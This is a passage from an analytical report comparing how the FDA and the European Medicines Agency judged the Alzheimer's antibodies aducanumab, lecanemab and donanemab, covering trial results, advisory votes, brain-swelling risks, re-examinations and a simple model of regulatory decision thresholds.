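The FDA's reviewers all accepted that ENGAGE was negative. They disagreed about how much this detracted from EMERGE.

Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, called EMERGE "robust and exceptionally persuasive" and recommended ordinary approval. Patients on the high dose had also done better on three secondary measures of memory, thinking and daily activities. These measures overlap only partly with CDR-SB, so he thought it unlikely that chance had produced the whole pattern. He also relied on Study 103, or PRIME, a small early trial in which patients on higher doses tended to decline less. The clinical pharmacology team agreed. It ran simulations and concluded that a false positive in EMERGE was very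 unlikely, and that ENGAGE's high-dose result was probably a false negative.

Massie replied that only the analyses Biogen had specified in advance were valid for the two large trials, and these gave one positive result and one negative. He gave PRIME little weight because it was small and Biogen had not designed it mainly to test efficacy. Its investigators had also enrolled the dose groups one after another, so some patients on the drug were compared with placebo patients from a different period. He also questioned the secondary measures. The low dose had failed on the main endpoint, and on his reading of Biogen's plan, further tests of the high dose could raise the chance of at least one false positive to 9.75 per cent. His superiors in the Office of Biostatistics agreed with his review.

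On 6 November 2020 the FDA took aducanumab to an advisory committee, which voted on the four questions in the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). BioSpace (2020) reported the results of the first two votes, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reported the results of the last two.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
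| Does PRIME provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of Alzheimer's disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given the exploratory analyses, PRIME and the biological effect, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that it works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question favoured the drug because the experts had to disregard the failed trial, but only one of the eleven voted yes. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine on the committee, mentioned changes to the trial protocol and possible unblinding, in remarks quoted by Drug Discovery and Development. A patient who develops ARIA and needs extra scans may guess that the infusion contains the drug, and that guess could affect an interview about symptoms. Biogen had tried to prevent this by having different clinicians rate and treat patients, and the FDA found no sign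 that unblinding explained the difference between the trials' results.

Nobody asked the committee whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. The third question came closest because it concerned the drug's effect on the biology of the disease, but a drug can have a strong effect of that kind without helping patients. Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, told the members that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy.

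### From slower decline to less amyloid

The FDA changed its approach the following spring. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, reconstructs the sequence from internal records. On 7 April 2021, an internal council of senior FDA experts gave an unfavourable opinion on ordinary approval. The council didn't discuss accelerated approval because nobody had presented it to them. Nineteen days later, the neuroscience office proposed accelerated approval to Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre. She supported it, as did the heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported that Sylva Collins, director of the Office of Biostatistics, said the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. The FDA approved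 the drug on 7 June.

Until April, the reviewers argued about whether patients on aducanumab declined more slowly. Accelerated approval instead required them to decide whether the drug removes amyloid and whether removing amyloid is reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

The first question was easy to answer because amyloid fell in all three trials, and fell further with higher doses and longer treatment. On this question, ENGAGE counted as a positive trial. But it made the second question harder to answer, because patients on the high dose lost amyloid yet declined no more slowly than patients on placebo.

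The FDA gave six reasons for thinking that amyloid removal was nevertheless reasonably likely to predict a benefit:

1. Amyloid plaques are a defining feature of the disease, and inherited mutations affecting amyloid cause it.
2. Across the dose groups in the three trials, larger falls in amyloid went with slower decline, except in ENGAGE's high-dose group.
3. Patients in EMERGE and PRIME had both lost amyloid and declined more slowly.
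4. Results for six other antibodies showed a similar pattern, and the ones that removed little or no amyloid had failed.
5. Aducanumab also reduced markers of tau and nerve damage, which are thought to follow from amyloid.
6. In early data from a follow-up study, EMERGE patients whose amyloid had fallen furthest were more stable.

The third reason depends on the disputed clinical results, and the second and sixth partly do. A reader who thought EMERGE was a fluke would discount these reasons too, so the conflict between the trials still mattered after the move to a surrogate. The fourth reason brought in more independent evidence. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* identified donanemab and lecanemab, then still experimental, as two drugs whose data the reviewers had cited. Some of these results were not available when the advisory committee met. That is a fair reason for the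 FDA to have changed its view, but also a reason to have consulted the committee again.

Massie disputed the second reason because he found no compelling correlation between amyloid loss and slower decline among individual patients, which one would hope to see if losing amyloid slowed decline. The pharmacologists answered that individual comparisons mislead, because patients who lose a lot of amyloid may differ in other ways from those who lose little, whereas randomisation makes whole groups comparable. That is a good objection to relying on individual correlations, but the three trials had few groups to compare, and one of the two largest high-dose groups did not fit the pattern of slower decline with greater amyloid loss.

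The new conclusion also conflicted with the FDA's own guidance from February 2018, which was still in force. In it, the agency had told companies that there was not enough reliable evidence to treat an effect on amyloid as reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It promised to update the guidance after the approval.

The FDA defended its decision in Dunn (2021), *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, a letter to the committee's chairman. Dunn wrote that staff had discussed accelerated approval earlier in the drug's development and returned to it because of the uncertainty the advisers had identified. In the longer memorandum, the FDA acknowledged that companies often try to rescue a failed trial by pointing to a biomarker, and that this is usually inappropriate. It considered aducanumab different because the biomarker was central to the disease and one large trial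 had shown a clinical benefit. It also gave weight to patients and carers who said they wanted a drug that was likely to work, even if its benefit was uncertain.

Three members of the advisory committee resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Critics had a stronger case against two other parts of the decision. The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial, so doctors could have prescribed the drug for eight years without knowing whether it helped. It also approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in general, although Biogen had tested it only in the early stages. The FDA argued that the antibody would bind to amyloid at any stage, and that patients whose disease progressed should not lose access. Binding to amyloid suggests that the drug might remove plaques in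 later disease, but it isn't evidence that the drug would help those patients or be safe for them. A month later, at Biogen's request, the FDA changed the label to say that treatment should begin in the early stages.

### Contacts with Biogen

After the trials stopped, the FDA and Biogen set up a joint working group to analyse the data. The congressional staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, and found no official record of 66 of the calls and exchanges. An internal FDA review had already concluded that the contacts before Biogen applied were appropriate, given the need for a treatment, but that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects".

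The two sides also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and usually when its own reviewers agreed. FDA staff showed Biogen drafts of the agency's responses, and once asked the company to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's section. Massie's division had joined the working group at first, but received no further invitations after raising concerns in about October 2019. It learned of the joint document two or three days before its comments were due. The FDA's internal review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate while the reviewers disagreed so much.

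By working so closely with Biogen, the FDA lost some of the protection that independent review provides. The people who judged the exploratory analyses had helped to plan them, and the statisticians who doubted those analyses had less influence on what the outside experts read. This doesn't prove that Biogen changed the decision. FDA staff may have worked with the company because they already believed in the drug, and we can't tell from the records what they would have decided if they had worked with it less closely. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group whose complaint had prompted the internal review, proposed that staff who work this closely with a company before it applies should not review the application.

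### The European refusal

The CHMP adopted its negative opinion on 16 December 2021. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021) gives three main reasons.

The EMA's first objection was that nobody had established a link between the fall in amyloid and clinical improvement. This was consistent with the FDA's view that the link was reasonably likely, a weaker claim on which only American law allowed approval.

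The second ground was that the main trials conflicted and, taken together, did not show that the drug worked. The CHMP agreed on this with the FDA's statisticians and nearly all the American advisers. The FDA's leaders also accepted that the conflict left doubt about the clinical benefit. They responded by approving the drug based on its effect on amyloid and requiring another trial.

Third, the CHMP found that the trials had not shown the drug to be sufficiently safe, and it doubted that doctors could monitor and manage ARIA properly in ordinary practice. The FDA had reported these rates for patients whose planned dose was 10 mg/kg:

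| | Aducanumab 10 mg/kg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Any ARIA | 41% | 10% |
| ARIA-E (swelling) | 35% | 3% |

ARIA-E affected 42 per cent of ApoE4 carriers on this dose and 20 per cent of non-carriers. Among patients with any ARIA, 24 per cent had symptoms, most often a headache. Serious symptoms occurred in 0.3 per cent of all patients on the dose, and the swelling eventually cleared in 98 per cent of those who had it. The FDA concluded that a warning, regular scans and training for doctors would be enough, though it conceded that ARIA might differ outside trials. Investigators in the trials had scanned patients on a schedule and followed detailed rules for pausing treatment, and the trials could not show whether ordinary clinics would manage the same.

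The agencies' disagreement on safety seems to have been about more than the law, because they also differed on how well doctors would manage the same side effect. It is unclear how much this affected the result, because without a demonstrated benefit, even a modest risk makes the benefit-risk balance negative. The CHMP could probably have refused the drug on the first two grounds alone.

By the four-part test for matching evidence, this split is close to a disagreement over the same data. Both agencies relied on the same two large trials, which had ended in March 2019, so a later data cut-off can't explain the difference. Biogen asked the EMA to authorise the drug only for early disease, a narrower use than the first American label allowed, but that should have made approval easier in Europe. The important difference was the endpoint, because the FDA based its approval on amyloid while the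 CHMP looked for an effect on symptoms.

The EMA did not mention conditional marketing authorisation in its public explanation of the refusal, so it is unclear whether the CHMP formally considered it. That route probably wouldn't have changed the result, because it too requires a positive benefit-risk balance, and the CHMP had found the balance negative. The difference in law therefore explains only part of the split, since Collins and Massie worked under the American rules and still opposed approval.

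### How the drug's story ended

Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application on 20 April 2022, before the CHMP had finished. According to EMA's *Aduhelm*, Biogen said the committee had indicated that the company's data would not be enough for a positive opinion. The European Commission therefore never issued a formal refusal.

US sales of aducanumab depended largely on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Biogen had expected more than 85 per cent of its target patients to be on Medicare. It first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, then roughly halved the price because demand was weak. Its revenue from the drug in 2021 was only $3 million. On 7 April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in studies that federal health agencies had approved or supported. Within a month Biogen told investors that it was dismantling most of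 its sales operation for the drug.

In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue aducanumab and stop ENVISION, the confirmatory trial. The company said it wanted to use the money for other Alzheimer's treatments, including lecanemab, and that the decision was not due to safety or efficacy concerns.

These events don't settle which agency was right. The withdrawal suggests only that the CHMP was unlikely to change its mind. Medicare's decision supports the CHMP's view a little more, because Medicare's officials also found the evidence of benefit inadequate. But they were deciding whether treatment was "reasonable and necessary" for Medicare's patients, not reviewing the FDA's decision. Poor sales reflect price, publicity and insurance coverage as well as doctors' opinions of the drug.

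The FDA justified approving aducanumab under uncertainty by requiring a trial, ENVISION, to test whether the full dose slows decline. Biogen ended the trial before it produced an answer. Even a clear result would not have fully vindicated either agency, because both had to judge the drug on the evidence available at the time. Lecanemab later slowed decline, which makes the FDA's prediction about amyloid more plausible but doesn't show that aducanumab would have done the same.

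## Lecanemab: an accepted effect, weighed differently against harm

Lecanemab was simpler to judge than aducanumab because its one large trial succeeded, and both agencies accepted that patients on the drug had declined more slowly. The FDA approved it twice in 2023, first based on its effect on amyloid and then based on its effect on symptoms. In July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal because it thought the benefit too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Less than four months later, the committee accepted the drug by 17 votes out of 32, for a group that excluded the patients at highest risk.

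### The Clarity AD trial

Eisai, a Japanese company, developed lecanemab with Biogen. Their main trial, Clarity AD, which the regulators call study 301, enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease and amyloid in the brain. Investigators randomly assigned 898 to lecanemab and 897 to placebo, both infused every two weeks for 18 months. Everyone on the drug received 10 mg/kg, whatever their ApoE4 status, so there was no mid-trial dose change to dispute.

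The main measure was again CDR-SB. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024), which uses lecanemab's brand name, reports that the average score rose by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo. Patients on the drug therefore declined about 27 per cent less, a difference of 0.45 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). If lecanemab had no effect, fewer than one trial in 10,000 would produce a difference this large.

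The estimated effect is only slightly larger than the 0.39 points in EMERGE, aducanumab's successful trial. Clarity AD was more convincing because its estimate was more precise and no twin trial contradicted it. The CHMP later raised the fact that no twin trial had confirmed it either.

The EMA's outside neurology experts gave two reasons why the true effect might be smaller. First, patients who were doing badly on lecanemab may have dropped out because of side effects, which would have made the average result among those who stayed look better. When the EMA asked for an analysis that assigned the worst outcome to dropouts, the difference shrank to 0.25. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so 0.25 is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess. The second reason was unblinding, which was also a concern with aducanumab. About a quarter of patients on lecanemab had a reaction to the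 infusion, and some of them or their relatives may have guessed that they were on the drug, which could have affected the CDR-SB interviews.

ARIA-E, the swelling, appeared on the scans of 12.6 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 1.7 per cent on placebo. ARIA-H, the bleeding, appeared in about 17 and 9 per cent. Most of these patients had no symptoms, and 2.8 per cent of all patients on lecanemab had symptoms from swelling. Six patients on the drug and two on placebo had a brain bleed wider than a centimetre. These rates are well below aducanumab's, although comparisons between separate trials are inexact.

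Similar numbers of patients died in the two groups during the 18 months, six on lecanemab and seven on placebo. None of the deaths on lecanemab involved ARIA or a large bleed, while one on placebo did. In the extension that followed, when everyone could take lecanemab, three patients died with ARIA or large bleeds:

- a patient with two copies of ApoE4, who had several large bleeds after doctors gave a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke;
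- a patient with two copies, who had severe swelling and small bleeds;
- a patient with no copies, who had a large bleed.

All three were also on drugs that prevent or dissolve clots. Eisai calculated 0.9 such deaths per 1,000 patient-years on lecanemab and 0.8 on placebo, and called the rates similar. But these rates are based on three deaths and one death, respectively, so lecanemab could still increase the risk severalfold.

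### Two American approvals

The FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval on 6 January 2023, relying on an earlier trial, study 201, in which the drug had cleared amyloid. As with aducanumab, the FDA judged that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. The CHMP later counted study 201 as a weakness in the dossier because it had missed its primary clinical endpoint.

The FDA's reliance on a surrogate mattered much less this time because the confirmatory trial was already complete. Clarity AD had reported its main results in September 2022, and Eisai quickly applied to convert the approval into an ordinary one. Doctors waited six months for the FDA's decision on the clinical benefit, whereas with aducanumab the FDA had given Biogen until 2029 just to complete the confirmatory trial.

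On 9 June 2023 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether Clarity AD verified the drug's clinical benefit. All six voting members said yes. Most also thought doctors could manage the risks to patients with two copies of ApoE4 and patients on anticoagulants with adequate warnings and monitoring. The FDA granted traditional approval on 6 July.

The FDA added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, about ARIA. In it, the agency states that patients with two copies of ApoE4 have a higher risk and that doctors should test for the gene before treatment so that they can discuss that risk. The FDA didn't exclude these patients. It accepted that the balance of benefit and harm would differ between patients and left the choice to them and their doctors.

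### The European refusal

Eisai applied to the EMA on 9 January 2023, three days after the first American approval, so a late application doesn't explain why the European opinion came later. Eisai asked for an accelerated assessment, but the CHMP declined because it considered evidence from a single pivotal trial too weak to justify one. The committee then sent three rounds of questions, which Eisai took about nine months in total to answer, half the length of the review. The EMA also had to annul a meeting of its neurology experts in March 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled in a case about experts' conflicts of interest, and it convened a new one in June.

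Eisai asked the EMA in 2018 whether a conditional marketing authorisation might be feasible, but in 2023 it applied for an ordinary one. By the time the CHMP gave its opinion, the FDA's approval was also ordinary, based on symptoms. The legal difference over surrogate endpoints therefore explains almost none of this split, though it explained part of the one on aducanumab. The two agencies had the same pivotal trial, the same endpoint and, at first, the same patients, but the CHMP had another year of safety data.

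The expert group, which included patient representatives, agreed that the benefit was not clinically meaningful. It compared the result with the smallest change that matters to a patient, known as the minimal clinically important difference. On CDR-SB, the experts put this difference at 1 point for mild cognitive impairment and 1 to 2 points for mild dementia. On ADAS-Cog, a test of memory and thinking, they put it at 3 to 4 points, while lecanemab's advantage was 1.44 points.

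The most important scientific dispute in the case is probably whether that comparison is the right one. Researchers usually derive such thresholds by asking how much an individual patient's score must change before the patient, a relative or a doctor notices. The experts held that the same threshold also applies to the difference between two groups' averages, as is common in trials for slowly progressing neurological diseases. But patients on placebo lost only 1.66 points in 18 months. To reach a 1-point difference, a drug would have to slow their decline by 60 per cent. To reach 2 points, it would have to stop their decline and also improve their scores. People with mild dementia probably decline faster than the trial's average, so the 2-point threshold is less unrealistic for them, but a drug that slows decline can hardly meet this test in a short trial in early disease.

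The experts' conclusion may be right even if the threshold is wrong. An average benefit of 0.45 points could mean that nearly everyone declined slightly less or that a minority declined much less. If nearly everyone gained a little, few families would notice within 18 months. Supporters of the drug reply that a small difference may grow over several years, which would matter a great deal to someone in the early stages. The randomised comparison ended at 18 months, so it could not show whether this happens.

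The experts also worried about what treatment would require of patients and hospitals. Patients would need at least four MRI scans within 14 months, which they thought might be impractical in many countries. Doctors might have to withhold clot-dissolving drugs from a lecanemab patient who had a stroke, and a patient who could no longer speak couldn't tell emergency staff about the lecanemab. The experts thought an alert card would only partly solve this.

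On 25 July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal by consensus. The European Medicines Agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) explained that the effect on cognitive decline did not counterbalance the risk of serious side effects, which was highest in people with two copies of ApoE4. Formally, the committee found that Eisai had not sufficiently demonstrated the drug's safety. It did not dispute that the result was statistically significant, and Eisai later pointed out that efficacy was not itself a ground for the refusal.

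The committee's decision depended largely on its view of the benefit, because regulators accept far worse side effects from drugs that help more. It noted that the result came from a single trial, that the effect was small and that Eisai had designed the trial to detect a small effect. A trial large enough to do that can find a statistically significant benefit that patients may not care about. This doesn't make the estimate less reliable, though, so the criticism of the design concerns how much the benefit matters, not whether it exists.

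The CHMP also repeated an objection from the aducanumab case, that changes in individual patients' amyloid correlated poorly with changes in their symptoms. For aducanumab, this weakened the case for approval, because the FDA had relied on amyloid to predict a benefit. The lecanemab investigators had measured the benefit directly, so a poor correlation mainly weakens the claim that the drug alters the underlying disease, and with it the hope that the benefit will grow.

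### How re-examination changed the question

Eisai requested a re-examination in August. The CHMP appointed Peter Mol as rapporteur and Jan Mueller-Berghaus as co-rapporteur, replacing Alexandre Moreau and Thalia Marie Estrup Blicher. Eisai now proposed to treat only patients with one copy of ApoE4 or none. The neurology experts had agreed in June that doctors should not give the drug to patients with two copies, so the company was adopting advice the committee had received before the refusal.

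Eisai reanalysed Clarity AD without the 274 patients who had two copies of ApoE4. The table combines figures from the assessment report and the European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024).

| | All patients: lecanemab | All patients: placebo | One copy or none: lecanemab | One copy or none: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in CDR-SB | 1.21 | 1.66 | 1.22 | 1.75 |
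| ARIA-E | 12.6% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| ARIA-H | 16.9% | 8.9% | 12.9% | 6.8% |
| Bleed wider than 1 cm | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Excluding the two-copy patients increased the difference in CDR-SB between the treated and placebo groups from 0.45 to 0.535 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.293 to 0.778). The dissenting members gave the larger figure as 0.54 (0.30 to 0.77). The difference grew because the placebo group's average was worse without those patients, while the treated group's average hardly changed, so the increase is weak evidence that the drug works better in the remaining patients.

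It also isn't clear that patients with two copies get no benefit, although the trial seemed to suggest this. The CHMP's majority knew of no plausible biological explanation, and in July the committee had found the result puzzling because the drug's mechanism should suit carriers particularly well. With only 274 such patients, chance could hide a small benefit. Dropping the worst-performing subgroup after seeing the results usually makes the drug look more effective in the remaining patients. Eisai had a good independent reason to drop this subgroup, because its members had the most ARIA, but that reason supports the safety figures more than the improved efficacy figure.

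The improvement in safety was clearer. Among patients with two copies of ApoE4 who took lecanemab, a third had ARIA-E and 9.2 per cent had symptoms from it, compared with symptoms in 1.6 per cent of the other patients on the drug. Patients with two copies made up 16 per cent of those on the drug but 13 of the 25 with symptomatic ARIA-E. A blood test can identify them before treatment. Narrowing an indication works well when the harm is concentrated in people whom doctors can identify in advance, and the harm from lecanemab comes close to meeting that condition.

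But most of the risk of ARIA remained. In the full trial, lecanemab caused about 11 extra cases of ARIA-E for every 100 patients treated, and in the restricted group it caused between seven and eight. The excess of ARIA-H fell from eight cases per 100 patients to about six. The results alone don't seem to explain why a committee that had refused the drug by consensus now had a majority in favour.

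Eisai also offered safeguards. Under the final terms, every doctor and patient must join a controlled access programme, and the doctor must register the patient's ApoE4 status, scans and other details before the first infusion. Doctors may not start treatment in anyone who takes anticoagulants or whose first scan shows more than four small bleeds or other signs of severe amyloid disease in the blood vessels. Patients have an MRI scan before treatment and before the fifth, seventh and fourteenth doses. Eisai must follow all EU patients in a registry and report on side effects and disease progression.

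Eisai also presented data from ordinary clinics. By 5 July 2024, patients in the United States, and a few in China, had accumulated more than 3,125 patient-years of treatment, and a Japanese study had enrolled about 2,440 patients. Re-examination is limited to existing data, but the committee could consider these because they predated its July opinion. Eisai argued that the pattern of ARIA matched that in the trial and that clinics were managing to follow the label.

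The committee knew of four deaths with ARIA or a large bleed among patients treated outside the trials, all in the United States, though little information was available about them. Nobody knew how many patients had taken the drug. Eisai showed how much this affects the estimated rate of fatal swelling. Dividing the deaths by patient-years gives about 0.1 per cent, but the rate would be about 0.04 per cent if 7,000 people had each taken the drug for four months. Counting people makes more sense than counting years because ARIA-E mostly occurs in the first six months. But 7,000 was only an example, and doctors don't report every death, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the risk.

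### Seventeen votes to fifteen

The CHMP adopted its positive opinion on 14 November 2024. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Minutes for the meeting on 11-14 November 2024* (2024), 17 of the 32 voting members supported it, one more than half. The vote was unusually close. At the same meeting, the committee backed one new cancer drug by 30 votes to two and settled most of its other opinions by consensus.

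Sixteen people signed the dissent, though only 15 votes were outside the majority. The extra signature was the Norwegian member's. Norway and Iceland send members to the CHMP who state a position but don't have a vote, and the Icelandic member agreed with the majority.

The dissenters included the committee's vice-chair and three of the four people who had led the two assessments. Moreau and Blicher, who had led the first, still opposed approval, as did Mol, who had co-led the second. Most of the members who knew the dossier best therefore opposed the drug. Their knowledge gives their view of the data extra weight, but no special authority on how much the drug must slow decline to justify a small risk of a fatal bleed.

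Both sides used the same trial and mostly the same numbers, and explained their reasons in the European Medicines Agency's assessment report.

| Issue | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| A single pivotal trial | Large enough, and it sufficiently demonstrated efficacy | A single trial should give especially compelling results, in clinical importance as well as statistics |
| Size of the benefit | The threshold for a meaningful difference is still in dispute; other analyses support the benefit | Limited, of uncertain clinical relevance, and similar to the effect in the population first proposed |
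| ARIA in the restricted group | Severe, serious and symptomatic cases are acceptably rare | 16.9% had some ARIA, about 2% had symptoms and 0.8% had serious events |
| Deaths | Mortality in the trial was similar on drug and placebo; new exclusions would avoid the worst combinations of risks | Deaths also occurred in the restricted group, and precautions cannot prevent them all |
| Controlled access and registry | Appropriate measures that will also fill gaps in the evidence | They help doctors choose patients, but do not change what the drug does to them |
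| Long-term effects | The groups' scores stayed apart for 36 months, which suggests more than relief of symptoms | Repeated bleeding and loss of brain volume may have consequences nobody has yet measured |

As evidence of benefit, the majority wrote that treated patients declined 33.5 per cent less, reached a given level of decline 6.1 months later and had a 34 per cent lower risk of progressing to the next stage of the disease. These findings overlap heavily. If patients decline at a steady rate, 33.5 per cent less decline over 18 months is equivalent to a delay of six months. The stage analysis uses a different outcome, but it comes from the same patients. The 33.5 per cent figure is also a little high, because the main estimate, a difference of 0.535 points, is about 30 per cent of the placebo group's decline of 1.75.

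The 36-month results add new evidence, but it is weaker than the evidence from the trial itself. After 18 months, the placebo patients could switch to lecanemab. If they never catch up with those who started earlier, early treatment may have had a lasting effect. But some patients didn't continue, and everyone who did knew they were taking the drug.

The dissenters made one weak argument about efficacy, which was that both groups had, on average, worsened by more than the threshold for meaningful change. That would be true in a trial of almost any drug that slowed the disease without stopping it, and it doesn't show whether the slowing was worthwhile. Their objection to relying on a single trial is much stronger. The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect of unblinding or drop-outs, which a second trial might have exposed.

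The two sides agreed on the numbers for harm but disagreed about how much to trust the precautions. The majority pointed out that two of the three patients who died in the extension had two copies of ApoE4, and that the new rules would have prevented some of the risk factors from occurring together. The dissenters stressed that people in the group to which treatment would be restricted had also died, including the third patient. Both points are correct, and the majority acknowledged that deaths in ordinary practice followed no clear pattern by genotype. The exclusions should reduce the number of deaths, but there were too few deaths to estimate by how much.

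The dissenters were also right that a registry doesn't protect the patients in it, though it may reveal a problem in time to help later ones. A registry of only treated patients also wouldn't show whether the drug was slowing their decline. But it can measure how often ARIA occurs in ordinary clinics, which was one of the dissenters' worries. They warned that ARIA might be more severe where patients had more other illnesses than those in the trial, or where clinics could not fully carry out the precautions.

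The trial gives some support to their concern about long-term harm. Of 79 patients who interrupted lecanemab because of ARIA, 69 started again, and 39 of these had ARIA a second time. Patients on the drug also lost more brain volume than those on placebo. The majority accepted that the significance of this extra loss was unclear, but found no consistent harm to cognition over 18 months and left the remaining questions to be studied through the registry.

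In November the majority also dropped repeated scans and genetic testing from the benefit-risk balance. The committee had listed the experts' worries about both in July, but the majority now decided that they were features of the treatment for patients to consider, not harms. The dissenters still mentioned the ethical problem that a patient's ApoE4 result reveals something about relatives' risk. Choices about what counts as a harm can change the outcome of a close decision without any new data.

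Public pressure may also have mattered, though its influence cannot be measured. Doctors' associations, patient groups and families wrote to the EMA during the re-examination, almost all in favour of approval. Alzheimer Europe (2024), a federation of patient associations, described the recent trials of amyloid antibodies as a turning point for the field. But the patient representatives in the EMA's expert group did not expect an effect of this size to make a significant difference to patients' lives. Neither the people who wrote to the EMA nor the few patient representatives it invited were a random sample of patients.

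### From a narrow majority to an authorisation

The European Commission usually turns a CHMP opinion into a decision within a couple of months. In January 2025 it instead asked the CHMP whether safety information that had emerged since November required a new opinion, and whether the safeguards were worded clearly enough for countries to apply them. The European Medicines Agency announced on 27 February that the CHMP saw no need to update its opinion.

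The Commission then put its draft decision to the member states' representatives. They didn't reach a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Commission took the draft to an Appeal Committee, also made up of national representatives, which delivered no opinion in March. EU rules allow the Commission to adopt a draft in that case, and it authorised lecanemab on 15 April 2025. That was 27 months after Eisai applied and 21 months after the FDA's ordinary approval.

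The FDA and the EU now agree on lecanemab for most patients with early disease, largely because the EU excluded the patients over whom they disagreed most. An American doctor may treat the roughly 15 per cent of patients with two copies of ApoE4 within the label after explaining the risk, but a European doctor may not. The EU also bars treatment of people on anticoagulants, for whom the FDA only advises caution. A count of final verdicts would record agreement on lecanemab and omit these differences.

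### Other regulators

By the time of the European refusal, regulators in Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Israel had also approved lecanemab, as Alzheimer Europe's *Eisai and Biogen to seek re-examination of the negative EMA opinion* (2024) reported. The UK regulator approved it in August 2024, less than a month after the CHMP's refusal, but not for patients with two copies of ApoE4. Australia's regulator refused it that autumn, confirmed the refusal on review in early 2025, and approved it later that year with the same genetic restriction. Canada's conditional approval also has that restriction.

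This convergence gives some support to the European compromise, but the five or six judgements were not independent. The later regulators knew what the earlier ones had decided, and companies learn to propose whatever indication succeeded elsewhere. The UK decision is the most informative because it came before the CHMP had accepted the restriction. The British regulator looked at much the same evidence in the same summer and concluded that restricting the drug to the narrower group was enough for its benefits to outweigh its harms.

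### Donanemab

Donanemab, an amyloid antibody from the American company Eli Lilly, went through almost the same sequence. In its main trial of 1,736 patients, those on the drug declined by about 0.7 points less on CDR-SB over 18 months than those on placebo. This difference was larger than lecanemab's, but ARIA-E was also more common, affecting 24 per cent of patients on donanemab and 2 per cent on placebo, and three patients died after serious ARIA.

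An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in June 2024 that Lilly's donanemab was effective and that its benefits outweighed its risks, and the FDA approved it in July with a boxed warning. The CHMP recommended refusal in March 2025. After Lilly asked for a re-examination, the CHMP recommended the drug in July 2025 for patients with one copy of ApoE4 or none. The European Commission authorised it that September.

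Lilly's one new argument for donanemab came from a further trial, in which 14 per cent of patients who built up to the full dose more gradually had ARIA-E after 24 weeks, compared with 24 per cent on the original schedule. The case therefore differed from lecanemab's in that the company changed how doctors would give the drug as well as who would receive it. The CHMP still initially recommended against approval, as it had with lecanemab, even though it had since accepted lecanemab for a restricted group. This suggests that the CHMP and the FDA consistently differ in how they handle patients with two copies of ApoE4, and that their disagreement was not just the result of one close vote.

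BioCentury's *Leqembi marks fifth disagreement between FDA and CHMP on neurology medicines* (2024) counted lecanemab as the fifth drug for a neurodegenerative disease in several years that the FDA had approved and the CHMP had then rejected. Across all new drugs from 2014 to 2016, by contrast, the FDA was more often the stricter agency on first decisions. Five cases can't establish a rate, but the FDA does seem to accept smaller or less certain benefits for neurodegenerative diseases.

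### A new scan after early deaths

In August 2025, after reports of deaths early in treatment, the FDA recommended an extra MRI scan for lecanemab patients between the second and third infusions. The previous American schedule, like the one the CHMP had accepted, began monitoring before the fifth infusion, about eight weeks into treatment. The third infusion comes at about four weeks, so doctors can now detect early swelling a month sooner and pause the drug.

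The FDA's decision to add a scan partly supports the CHMP dissenters, who had warned that ordinary clinics might miss ARIA and that the agreed precautions wouldn't prevent every death. It doesn't show that they were right to oppose approval, because a drug's benefit can still outweigh a risk that needs closer monitoring. The FDA concluded that lecanemab's does and kept it on the market, including for patients with two copies of ApoE4.

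## Why the same evidence can justify opposite decisions

A drug regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a drug whose harms outweigh its benefits (a Type I error) or refuse one whose benefits outweigh its harms (a Type II error). Reducing the risk of one usually raises the risk of the other. *Threshold-crossing*, a paper on trial design, explains that a higher hurdle for efficacy means fewer false approvals but more false refusals. Two agencies that agree about a drug's benefits and harms may therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about which mistake to risk.

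### The decision threshold

A small model makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a drug's benefit is worth its harm, A the loss from approving a bad drug, and R the loss from refusing a good one. If the agency approves, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)A. If it refuses, its expected loss is pR. Approval is the better choice when

(1 − p)A < pR, which is the same as p > A / (A + R).

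The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. It depends only on how large A is relative to R.

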